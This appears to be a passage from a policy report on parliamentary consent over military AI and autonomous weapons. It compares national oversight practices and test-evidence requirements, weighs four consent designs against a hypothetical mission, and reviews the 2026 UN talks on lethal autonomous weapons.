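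The argument for letting companies set the limits is that their engineers know the models best and can refuse quickly, but refusal worked only until the Pentagon found another supplier. The executive branch knows more about operations and can keep secrets, but its rules last only as long as its leaders want them. Congress moves slowly, as the fate of the 2027 provisions shows, and its members depend on the companies and the executive branch for most of what they know about the technology.

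### The House of Lords and British ministers

British ministers have argued that they already have the right policy and do not need a law. On 1 December 2023 a special committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, published *Proceed with Caution*, a report on AI in weapon systems. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep people in control throughout a system's life, and rule out AI in nuclear command and control. It also argued that Parliament should be at the centre of decisions about developing and using these weapons, and that Parliament needed enough information to do so.

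The government replied in February 2024 and declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons because it expected campaigners to treat any official wording as the starting point for a treaty banning certain systems. Ministers thought such a ban would harm British defence while Russia was developing the technology for its war in Ukraine. They repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and that there would always be "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that select and attack targets. They also promised to keep political control of nuclear weapons in human hands, but did not rule out AI elsewhere in the command system.

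Labour ministers have largely kept this position since taking office in July 2024. The defence ministry published internal rules on dependable AI that November, and in 2025 the government announced a "digital targeting web" that would link sensors, software and weapons across the armed forces by 2027. Ministers could build that network without breaking their promise about fully autonomous weapons, because people would still approve the targets.

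A promise not to develop a category of weapon means little if the government refuses to define the category, because ministers can always say that a new system has some human involvement and so is not fully autonomous. The refusal also makes parliamentary consent harder to design, since a rule requiring a vote before Britain fielded an autonomous weapon would need to define the term. Such definitions are difficult, as ministers say, but the Pentagon has had one since 2012, and it did not stop the United States from developing the weapons.

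### Belgium and the European Union

In July 2018, Belgium's Chamber of Representatives adopted a resolution calling on the government to support an international ban on what members called killer robots and to ensure that Belgian forces never used them. The resolution also asked Belgium to work towards an internationally agreed definition of these weapons.

Unlike Belgium's laws on landmines and cluster munitions, the resolution does not bind the government or create an offence. A Belgian minister who bought an autonomous weapon would face political criticism but not a court case over the purchase. The difference is partly due to timing. In 2018 there was little for inspectors to count, as there had been with mines, and members were asking the government to help define what it should prohibit.

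The European Parliament adopted a similar resolution in September 2018 by 566 votes to 47, with 73 abstentions. Part of this position became binding in the 2021 regulation creating the European Defence Fund, which Parliament adopted together with the member states' governments. The regulation bars the fund from paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control" over strikes against people, but still allows funding for early warning systems and countermeasures.

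The fund's ban resembles the spending restrictions that Congress once placed on anti-satellite tests, and officials can similarly enforce it by rejecting an application before any money is spent. Its scope is narrow, however. The fund has about 8 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, while the EU's members spent more than 300 billion euros on defence in 2024. A company could develop a weapon that the fund excludes with a national grant. It could also use the fund's money for an autonomous system that attacks only vehicles and other equipment, although vehicles often have people in them.

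The European Union's general law on AI, adopted in 2024, exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Governments had insisted that national security was their own responsibility, so control over these weapons remains with national parliaments. None of them appears to have passed a law requiring its consent before the armed forces field an autonomous weapon. The nearest equivalent is a general power over large purchases, such as the Bundestag's 25-million-euro rule.

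## What legislators can know about an AI system

If a parliament required its consent before the armed forces fielded an AI weapon, its members would have to judge a system that most of them had never seen in use. Officials keep much information about weapons and operations secret. Even the engineers who trained a model often cannot explain why it identified one vehicle as a tank and another as a tractor. Members who could not overcome these barriers would share responsibility for the decision but have little influence on it.

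### The double black box

The law professor Ashley Deeks calls this combination a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. One box is official secrecy. Members of Congress learn about secret programmes mostly from the officials who run them, and American courts usually defer to the government on national security. *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book published by the Miller Center, cites the Gulf of Tonkin incident of 1964. The White House reported two North Vietnamese attacks on American destroyers, the second of which never took place, and within days Congress gave Lyndon Johnson an open-ended authorization to use force. Deeks thinks Congress would probably have been less generous if more members had known the truth.

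The AI itself is the other black box. A committee can ask a human planner why she chose a target, but it is harder to find out which factors affected a model's output. Deeks adds that engineers gain power over operations because they decide what a system should prioritize. The officials who brief members may not understand the AI either. Numerous officials admitted to staff of the National Security Commission on AI, a body Congress created, that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

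Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, reviewed Deeks's book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (2025). Patel agrees with Deeks about the problem but doubts part of the proposed solution. Deeks wants the executive to notify Congress of certain AI decisions, much as presidents must report the use of force. Patel objects that such rules depend on separate, identifiable actions, while software that supports commanders may run continuously. She also asks whether members of Congress and their staff could evaluate the information they received. Her first objection applies well to Maven, which can rank thousands of targets in a campaign. It applies less to a weapon, because someone signs a dated decision to field it.

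Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown University, questioned whether AI that is generally accurate is fundamentally different from the secret techniques intelligence agencies already use, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*. Congress has long paid for missiles and satellites whose workings few members understand. But people can learn a good deal about how the next missile will fly from a few dozen launches, whereas a trained model can fail badly in conditions that look only slightly different to a person.

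Technical training would help legislators only to a degree. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) separates systems that are opaque only to people without such training from systems that nobody, including the developer, can fully understand. Hiring experts solves the first problem but not the second. Some developers add software that explains a model's outputs, but *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) warns that models with such software can be just as opaque as those without it. Legislators would therefore do better to ask for evidence of how a system behaves than for an explanation of its reasoning.

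### How members learn secrets now

Several parliaments have a small committee that can receive secret documents in closed session. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared six such committees to find out whether any could receive a report on an autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its approval.

| Country | Body | Access to a particular current operation |
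|---|---|---|
| Australia | Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | None; the law excludes past, current and planned operations |
| Britain | Intelligence and Security Committee | Generally none while the operation lasts |
| France | Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | None, and no access to the government's instructions for it |
| Germany | Parliamentary Oversight Panel | Partial for the intelligence services; does not cover the Bundeswehr's cyber forces |
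| India | Standing Committee on Defence | No legal right to secret briefings |
| United States | House and Senate intelligence committees | Yes for covert action, but not for all military operations |

Malik and colleagues concluded that only the American committees could lawfully receive such a report. They explained the pattern as a bargain in which governments opened their files on condition that members did not second-guess operations in progress. Canada's milder rule lets a minister block a review of a current operation, but the minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does.

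These findings have limitations. Malik and colleagues coded the statutes themselves and checked the results with a language model rather than a second human coder. They treat American reporting on military cyber operations as quarterly, overlooking the 48-hour notice for sensitive ones. Most of the bodies they compared oversee intelligence agencies, while defence and budget committees, which would be more likely to vote on a weapon, have their own rules.

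Members can also read secret papers without taking them away. In Germany they read the more highly classified documents in a secure office of the Bundestag and may not discuss the contents in public. Resilience Media reported that the *Financial Times* had obtained papers sent to the budget committee about the loitering munitions, and that the number of drones was blacked out. Members may have received the number separately. Reading papers in a secure room works well enough for prices and delivery dates, but a member may learn little from a technical annex without an engineer to consult.

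Governments brief only a few legislative leaders on the most sensitive matters. In extraordinary circumstances, an American president can limit notice of a covert action to the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. This is quick and reduces the risk of a leak. British ministers make the same argument for launching strikes before Parliament debates them.

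A briefing of this kind failed in July 2003. The Bush administration told Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, about a secret programme that monitored some Americans' international communications without warrants. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, Rockefeller said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Since he could not consult his staff or a lawyer, he felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it. He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure offices, and the public learned of the programme from the *New York Times* more than two years later. The administration could claim that it had informed Congress, but Rockefeller could not judge the technology or warn his colleagues. A lawyer and an engineer with security clearances would have helped him a great deal and added little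 risk of a leak.

Outside auditors served members better in 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to examine cuts that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had made to the Pentagon's testing office. The auditors reviewed staffing data, interviewed officials and briefed the defence committees' staff in May. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Two members of Congress then used the findings in a public letter to Hegseth. The audit worked because the auditors had access and specialist knowledge and could publish their conclusions. It took about six months, so this kind of audit suits a standing programme better than an urgent vote.

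### Evidence to ask for before a vote

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require a standard "model card" before the Pentagon awards a contract for an AI system. The card would state which assessments the maker had performed, describe representative training data, and list known failures and appropriate uses. This would be a good start, but a member of Congress deciding on a weapon would need to know more about its performance.

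A test result means little without the task and the setting. Members should know which targets the system had to find, in what terrain and weather, whether the testers used jamming and decoys, and how many trials they ran. The Bundestag's budget committee voted on Helsing's HX-2 drone after 17 successful test flights out of 17, but a drone that failed on 16 percent of flights would still have about a one in twenty chance of 17 successes in a row.

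Members also need error rates for each type of target. A system with a low average error rate may recognize tanks almost perfectly but often mistake ambulances for military trucks. The 25 percent hit rate that the Bundeswehr expects in combat measures how many drones reach their targets, not how often the software proposes the wrong one.

Even separate error rates can mislead when real targets are rare. Suppose software that looks for missile launchers among trucks flags 95 percent of the launchers and ignores 95 percent of the trucks. Its maker can truthfully call it 95 percent accurate. The table shows its results on a test range with equal numbers of both, and on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher.

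| | Test range | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 1,000 | 20 |
| Trucks present | 1,000 | 1,980 |
| Launchers flagged | 950 | 19 |
| Trucks flagged by mistake | 50 | 99 |
| Share of flagged vehicles that are launchers | 95% | 16% |

On the road, about five of every six vehicles the software flags are trucks, even though it is 95 percent accurate. Only one vehicle in 100 there is a launcher, so software that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate but would find no launchers. For nine out of ten flagged vehicles to be launchers, the makers would have to cut the share of trucks flagged by mistake from 5 percent to about 0.1 percent. A member therefore needs to know the false alarm rate and roughly how many harmless objects the system will scan for each real target.

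The same example shows why legislators also need evidence that the human check works. If an operator correctly rejected nine out of ten of the mistaken flags and approved every launcher, about a third of the approved targets would still be trucks. If the 118 flagged vehicles came up within an hour, the operator would have about 30 seconds for each. Officials should report not only that a person approves each strike, but also how much time operators had in exercises and how often they rejected wrong targets that testers had planted among the right ones.

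Performance also changes with the surroundings. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes AI's "brittleness", a rapid decline when conditions differ from those in the training data, sometimes in ways a person would think irrelevant. For example, a model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Testers can measure this by trying a system in places and weather that are new to it. But Assaad and Dorsey argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025) that it is almost impossible to build a dataset that covers every aspect of a battlefield. Members should therefore also get a list of conditions in which nobody has tested the weapon, so that they can limit its use or accept the risk knowingly.

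Once soldiers use a system, incident reports can show where test results were wrong. The repository proposed in the US Senate would collect these reports, but legislators would also need to know how often units used the system, because ten wrong identifications in 50 flights would be much more alarming than ten in 50,000. Units may also fail to notice mistakes, particularly when a drone destroys both the target and its own recording.

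Some of this information has to stay secret, because an enemy who knew that a drone could not recognize tanks under netting would hide its tanks that way. A cleared committee could see the full results, and the rest of the chamber could see the tasks, the number of trials and any failure to meet the committee's limits. The public version would reveal less about a weapon's weak points while still showing voters that someone had checked the test results.

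### When the approved system changes

All this evidence describes one version of a system. A trained model stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers called weights, and retraining it on new images can change most of them. Engineers can list the lines they edited in ordinary software, but they cannot list every change in behaviour by reading the new weights. An update that helps a drone recognize tanks under netting may also make it more likely to mistake a covered tractor for a tank.

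A weapon's makers could make it worse for one war by improving it for another. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that repeated tuning for a narrow setting can reduce a system's performance in places it was trained for but never field-tested in. Under the innovation clause in the German contracts, the drones that soldiers eventually use may behave differently from the ones members considered in February 2026.

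A system can also stop matching what legislators approved without any change to its software. Assaad and Dorsey note that Maven began as a tool for analysing video, but operators experimented with it and began using it for targeting. They call this "intention creep" and conclude that a single legal review before deployment is no longer enough. An enemy's new decoys have a similar effect because they raise the software's error rates.

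Testers can catch many of these changes by running the old and new versions on the same images and comparing their errors for each type of target. They should keep those images from the maker, who could otherwise train the model to pass the test. This takes far less time than live flights, so testers could do it even when updates are frequent. Live flights would still be necessary when an update changed how a weapon chooses targets or what an operator must approve.

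Members could pass an authorization that would remain valid after software updates by approving a task, a setting and maximum error rates instead of a particular version. They could require officials to seek new approval if a new version exceeded those limits or commanders wanted to use the system for something else. Officials would find such limits easier to apply than the "materially differ" test in Schiff's bill. But an update could pass every test and still fail in a situation that no tester had thought of.

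### Who can check the evidence

Congress created the Pentagon's testing office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in trials or when soldiers used them. The office is independent of the programmes it judges and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress, but few other legislatures have a comparable office.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He judged that much of its work was redundant and that it slowed the fielding of new weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Authorized civilian posts then fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, according to GAO findings quoted in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The GAO also found that staff lost access to test data for about two months because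 the Pentagon had stopped a support contract.

The administration then asked Congress for $112.4 million for operational testing in 2027, down from $336.1 million in 2026, according to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), part of the Pentagon's budget request. The $224 million cut is less than a tenth of one percent of the $344 billion requested for all research, development and testing. Slow testing can delay weapons soldiers need, as Hegseth argues, but the testing office would also have to check autonomous weapons if the Senate committee's framework became law.

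The office may not oversee an AI weapon at all. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, and in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route. Some of the office's staff told the GAO that the armed forces could use the route to avoid certain tests. The GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes and of classified ones.

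By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. In their letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth to restore them and argued that the law requires an unclassified version. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported the dispute at the end of August. Without the reports, members who do not sit on a defence committee are less likely to hear that a weapon performed badly.

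Legislatures' own staff can analyse evidence but rarely produce it. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it stopped funding the office to save money. The GAO has since built up a technology team. The Bundestag commissions studies from an outside office for technology assessment, which published one on autonomous weapons in 2020. The Bundestag also has a research service that answers members' questions. *Bundestags-Gutachten sieht Bedenken bei Bundeswehr-Kamikazedrohnen* (2026) reports that in November 2026, about nine months after the vote on the loitering munitions, the research service raised considerable questions about using AI-guided drones of this kind under international law. That advice would have been more useful to members before the budget committee set its conditions.

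Deeks proposes that Congress create a joint committee on AI with permanent staff, which she describes in Just Security's *The Double Black Box* as a kind of in-house think tank. Its staff could read test reports for members and notice what was missing. The committee would still depend on the Pentagon for the data unless Congress also gave its staff the right to attend tests and question the engineers who ran them.

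## Four ways to apply consent to military AI

Legislators need a procedure for acting on test results, even good ones. They could name the permitted autonomous functions in each mission mandate, license a class of system until a set date, release money in instalments as tests succeed, or receive notice of important decisions with a fixed period to object.

### Where the designs come from

The mandate clause is a hypothetical extension of a German rule, constructed for comparison. A request to the Bundestag must already state the capabilities soldiers will take with them. The clause would add a list of what their software may do without a person, such as finishing an attack after the radio link fails. A related British bill, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Armed Conflict (Requirements) Bill* (2026), covers missions in general. It would require the Commons to approve any deployment for armed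 conflict in advance, after a minister had published the reasons, the objective, and assessments of whether the objective is viable and the deployment lawful. The same rules would apply when foreign forces use British bases. The bill had its first reading on 3 March 2026, two days after Keir Starmer agreed to such use without a vote.

Of the four approaches, the licence is closest to a published proposal. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that legislatures, not the executive alone, should authorize autonomous cyber weapons whose settings allow civilian types of target. It bases this on European rules for online platforms, under which restrictions on fundamental rights need parliamentary authority. This report extends the idea to drones and adds error limits and an expiry date.

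Payment in instalments is this report's own combination of the certifications that Congress demanded for binary chemical weapons and Germany's cap on orders of loitering munitions. Tying each payment to tests of AI software is also this report's idea.

The notice design builds on the 72-hour notice that Malik and colleagues propose for autonomous cyber operations. They looked back at three cases: Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges; NotPetya, a destructive Russian cyberattack of 2017; and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign to penetrate American infrastructure. In each case lawyers could attribute the operation to a state, but that state's legislature had not reviewed it. Malik and colleagues propose only a duty to notify, and the notice design adds a right to object.

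### What each design would require

The periods in the table are illustrative.

| | Mandate clause | Standing licence | Instalments | Notice and objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The government | The defence ministry | The defence ministry | The ministry informs a committee |
| Trigger | Sending armed forces abroad | Putting a class of system into service, at home or abroad | Reaching a spending limit | Approving a new system or a change in how it selects targets |
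| What members vote on | What software may do on this mission | A task, a setting and maximum error rates, for three years | The next payment, after test results | Whether to stop the decision within 14 days |
| Emergencies | Act first, then seek approval without delay | Exceed the licence for 30 days, then seek approval | Spend a small reserve without a vote | Act first, notify within 72 hours |
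| Software updates | New vote if an update adds a function not on the list | New vote if an update breaks a limit or changes who selects targets | New tests before the next payment | Notice before installation if target selection changes |
| Who enforces | A court, if a minority can sue | A court, using results from independent testers | The finance ministry and auditors | The committee, then the full chamber |

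The mandate clause should list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. A function that nobody foresaw would then be off limits until the government asked for it. But the Bundestag cannot amend a request, so in Germany ministers would write the list.

A licence needs a definition of the class it covers, and the available definitions differ widely. The draft definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) by the UN's group of experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) covers systems that work without human intervention, so it would leave out Germany's loitering munitions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use a broader test that includes any system that depends on AI and takes part in targeting or the use of force, even under human supervision. Their test suits a licence better because it would cover a drone even before an update reduced the operator's role.

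Expiry gives members a second chance to refuse, but a sudden end could leave soldiers without a weapon they rely on. A licence could therefore lapse in steps, ending new purchases first and use in the field a year later.

Instalments are the easiest limit to enforce because officials cannot pay a supplier without the money, but they do not restrict the use of drones already in store. A ministry could spend the first instalment, fail the next test and still send the drones it already has to war.

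A notice period takes the least parliamentary time, but its force depends on what happens after an objection. American law already requires that Congress be notified of large arms sales, which it can try to block by joint resolution. In May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both chambers voted to block several of them, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him. After *Chadha*, Congress could not give a committee the final word on autonomous weapons. A licence would avoid this problem, because Congress could forbid the Pentagon to field a class of weapon until a new law permitted it. Congress would then not need a two-thirds vote to stop the president.

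### One mission under four rules

Suppose a European country sends 300 soldiers to a multinational force that guards a ceasefire line. They take loitering munitions whose software proposes targets, and an operator approves each attack. If jamming cuts the radio link, a drone can still strike the approved vehicle. In the third month, the manufacturer sends an update that makes the software better at recognizing vehicles under netting and lets a drone that has lost its target look for another vehicle of the same type. In the fifth month, an ally outside the mission area comes under attack, and the government wants to send the drones there.

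With a mandate clause, parliament votes before the soldiers leave and permits strikes only on approved targets. The soldiers cannot use the new search function in month three without another vote. They can have the better recognition at once if the manufacturer can switch the search function off; otherwise they must wait for both. The clause also binds only this country's troops. Another contingent may fly the same drone with the search function on, and the force commander may give that contingent the sectors with the worst jamming.

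The attack on the ally creates a new mission. Under rules like Germany's, the government can use the emergency clause and ask for approval afterwards, probably with a more permissive list, since members are unlikely to insist on the old limits while an ally is under fire. In a country that exempts alliance defence from the vote, there is no mandate to limit the drones, so they have the fewest restrictions in the heaviest fighting.

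Under a standing licence, parliament has approved the drones long before the mission, and nobody votes on the deployment. The update changes who selects the target, so the ministry may not install it anywhere, including on drones in barracks at home, until members amend the licence. Testers can compare the two versions in the meantime. The licence still applies in month five because it covers the weapon, not the mission. The ministry can exceed the licence for 30 days and must then get a vote. It may need to do this even with the old software, if members licensed the drone for open farmland and the ally's border runs through forest.

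Instalments barely affect the first five months. The ministry has already paid for the drones, and the supplier provides the update under the original contract, so neither the departure nor the new function requires a vote. Members find out when the ministry asks for the next payment and has to test the current version. By then soldiers may have used the search function for months. The attack on the ally also weakens the members' position, because the government will ask for all the remaining money at once and they will not want to refuse.

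With notice and objection, the committee hears about the update before installation and has 14 days to stop it. One such delay is tolerable, but if the manufacturer changes target selection every two weeks, the soldiers' software will always be one version behind. After the attack on the ally, the ministry installs any update it wants and notifies the committee within 72 hours. Members can still object, but units in combat would then have to go back to older software.

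Three of the designs catch the update before soldiers use it, but only the licence automatically keeps limits in place when the ally is attacked. However, the licence gives members no say over whether the country should join the mission. A legislature could combine a licence that sets the outer limits for a weapon with mandates that narrow them for particular missions. This would require more votes, some of them on details that few members understand.

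### Where the comparison with troops fails

Parliaments can control deployments partly because a deployment starts on a particular date. Reporters can publish that date, and the government has to decide before then whether to ask for approval. Military AI seldom has such a date. Even automatic target-seeking has no obvious starting point. *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons* (Fleming, 2025) illustrates this with the Mark 24 Fido, an American torpedo that from 1943 homed in on the sound of German submarines. No parliament would want to vote on every torpedo since, and it is hard to say when a vote became necessary.

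Consent is harder still to apply to planning software. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe AI agents that set goals and act on them inside battle management systems, the software commanders use to direct their forces. They cite figures of 95 percent automation for tactical systems and 80 percent for strategic ones, though what counts as automated is open to argument. They also warn of emergent behaviour, meaning unexpected results when the parts of a complex system interact. Nobody approves emergent behaviour, so it would not trigger a rule based on a government's decision, and only limits on results, such as maximum error rates, could apply to it.

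Much military AI never crosses a border, so a rule about sending forces abroad may not apply to it. Licences and purchase votes avoid this gap because they cover systems at home, but they need some other threshold, since a parliament has no reason to vote on software that orders spare parts.

Compliance is also harder to see with software than with troops, who visibly come home when a legislature recalls them. If the legislature withdraws permission for a software function, an engineer changes a setting that another engineer can change back, so members would have to rely on logs and inspections.

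The two kinds of vote also require different judgments from members. Whether to join a war is mainly a political question, and an elected member has as much right to an opinion on it as a minister. Whether a false alarm rate is acceptable is partly a technical question. But deciding whether a machine may choose whom to attack is a moral and political choice that testers cannot make for members.

These differences weaken the analogy but do not destroy it, because some uses of force are also gradual and hidden. *Mind the Gap*, a British paper, describes how governments have turned to covert methods that the convention on consulting Parliament does not cover. The analogy works best for the decision to field a weapon and worst for general software that commanders gradually start using for targeting.

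### Lost speed

Members of parliament can vote on a licence while the weapon is still in testing, as the German budget committee did with loitering munitions, so the vote need not cause the delay in battle that opponents of consent fear. The Bundestag has also approved urgent new missions in three to seven days.

Updates are harder to handle, because if parliament reviewed every new version, the delay would put soldiers at risk. Legislators can reduce this risk by voting only on changes to what a weapon may attack or who selects its targets. An update that only improved resistance to jamming would then need no vote. Some updates, like the one in the invented case, will make both kinds of change, and for those the delay is a real drawback of requiring consent.

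### Rivals with no such check

A country that seeks parliamentary approval for military AI may fall behind one that does not. Palantir, which sells military software, told the House of Lords committee on AI weapons that a race for these technologies was probably emerging, if it had not already begun. But it added that Western commitments to the laws of war rule out "writing a blank check for technological advancement at all costs". According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Commons in June 2025 that Britain maintained responsible AI "in the face of adversaries perhaps using AI in malign ways".

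Russia's constitution requires the upper house of parliament to approve the use of forces abroad. Its members did so unanimously on 22 February 2022, two days before the full invasion of Ukraine. The relevant difference between rival states is whether members of parliament can safely vote no.

Some evidence supports the objection. Germany argued about armed drones for so long that its soldiers never had them in Afghanistan. Nobody can know how many soldiers the drones would have saved, but commanders who asked for them had reason to be angry. But parliaments can also speed up weapons they want. Members of the Bundestag themselves pushed for the loitering munitions in 2025.

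Haste also has military drawbacks. Nehal Bhuta, the law professor whom Fleming interviewed, fears that states rushing to keep up will leave out safeguards, raising the risk of escalation and unintended conflicts. A drone that attacks its own side gives a state no advantage over its rivals. Waiting for consent is worthwhile if the tests behind it find such faults, but a vote without tests would waste time.

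### Votes that legitimize

A vote meant to limit a weapon can protect it after a fatal mistake, because the parties that approved the weapon may be reluctant to question it, as with the war in Afghanistan. The language of some supporters adds to this worry. The House of Lords' AI in Weapon Systems Committee wanted the government to achieve "public understanding and democratic endorsement" of AI in weapons, which sounds more like winning support than accepting a limit. KAS, a German foundation close to the Christian Democrats, describes the Bundestag's mandates as the source of legitimacy for armed missions.

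Notice and objection is the riskiest of the four designs, because members who stay silent appear to have agreed, perhaps to a document they could not discuss or did not understand. Releasing money in instalments is less risky, because a member who funds further testing has not endorsed the weapon's use. Under a licence, legislators could require the ministry to publish the conditions and any breaches, and could let a minority of members demand a hearing after a serious incident. The opposition could then criticize the government for breaking the terms without disowning its own vote.

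Approval by officials alone also gives a weapon legitimacy, because ministers will say that it passed every legal and technical review. But voters will find no record of who in parliament was for or against it.

### Decisions for commanders and lawyers

Military officers understand weapons better than most legislators, and Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires the many countries that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* proposes strengthening these reviews for cyber weapons by adding an independent expert on AI governance and a specialist in the laws of war to the panel. The state would deposit the findings with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) within 90 days of the weapon being ready for use. Legislators would want the findings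 earlier, since a review that arrives three months after a weapon is ready could come too late to inform the vote on fielding it.

Lawyers can determine whether a weapon is lawful, but a country may not want even a lawful weapon. Belgium's parliament, for example, banned cluster munitions before any treaty did. Under all four designs, members of parliament would only set conditions in advance, not choose targets.

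The objection is correct that a mandate can be too detailed. A rule for how long an operator must look at each image, for example, could be wrong in many of the situations soldiers meet. Members of parliament can reasonably decide whether a person must approve each target, and require officials to show that operators have enough time to do it. Commanders should decide how to organize that work.

### The UN talks

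The last objection is that weapons rules belong in a treaty, because national limits bind only the countries that adopt them. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result.

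In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", that is, whether it would be binding. The group met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. According to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report characterizes lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the laws of war apply to them, requires human judgment and control, and sets out measures on risk and accountability. The Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, before the text was public, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

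Governments disagreed about what the agreed text committed them to. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced large changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey stated that the references to control and judgment created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. It also opposed using the text as the basis for a binding treaty.

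The member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiations or were open to them, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that nearly 100 countries favoured negotiating a ban. Jurist's description is safer, because being open to negotiations is a weaker commitment than wanting a ban.

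The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The talks ended early on 21 November. The experts received a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only at the end whether it will be binding.

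The Swiss chair of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years", as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal by the end of 2026. The new mandate still goes further than earlier ones, because the experts may now work on an instrument and not just its elements.

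So a legislature that waits for the treaty will wait until at least 2028, but the Bundeswehr expects its first loitering munitions in 2027. Parliaments would also have to ratify a binding protocol and turn it into national law. If the text leaves the forms of human control to each state, as Russia wants, each state will have to define them, and its legislature is an obvious candidate to do so. In 2024, members of parliament from more than 140 countries approved a resolution of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a global organization of legislatures. The resolution urged parliaments to ban fully autonomous weapons that violate the laws of war, regulate the others and hold governments to account (IPU, 2024).

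The talks do not cover all military AI either. The convention deals with weapons, so the talks mostly exclude software that proposes targets to an officer. UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), a ministerial answer of 20 October, points to other work on military AI through the United Nations, NATO and a series of conferences called Responsible AI in the Military Domain. That work has so far produced no binding limits on such software.

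Unlike national votes, a treaty could restrain several rivals at once and prevent what Austria's delegate called a "myriad of national approaches". Bhuta doubts that a complete ban would work, because some states would refuse it and new technology could fall outside its wording. He thinks states could converge on common regulations, and national licences could supply tested wording for them.

Governments that want binding rules could also negotiate outside the consensus forum. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* indicates the potential support in the UN General Assembly. No country has a veto there, but voting for a resolution commits a state to little. Countries negotiated the bans on mines and cluster munitions outside the convention after talks within it had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, and they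 would probably stay out of a new one too.
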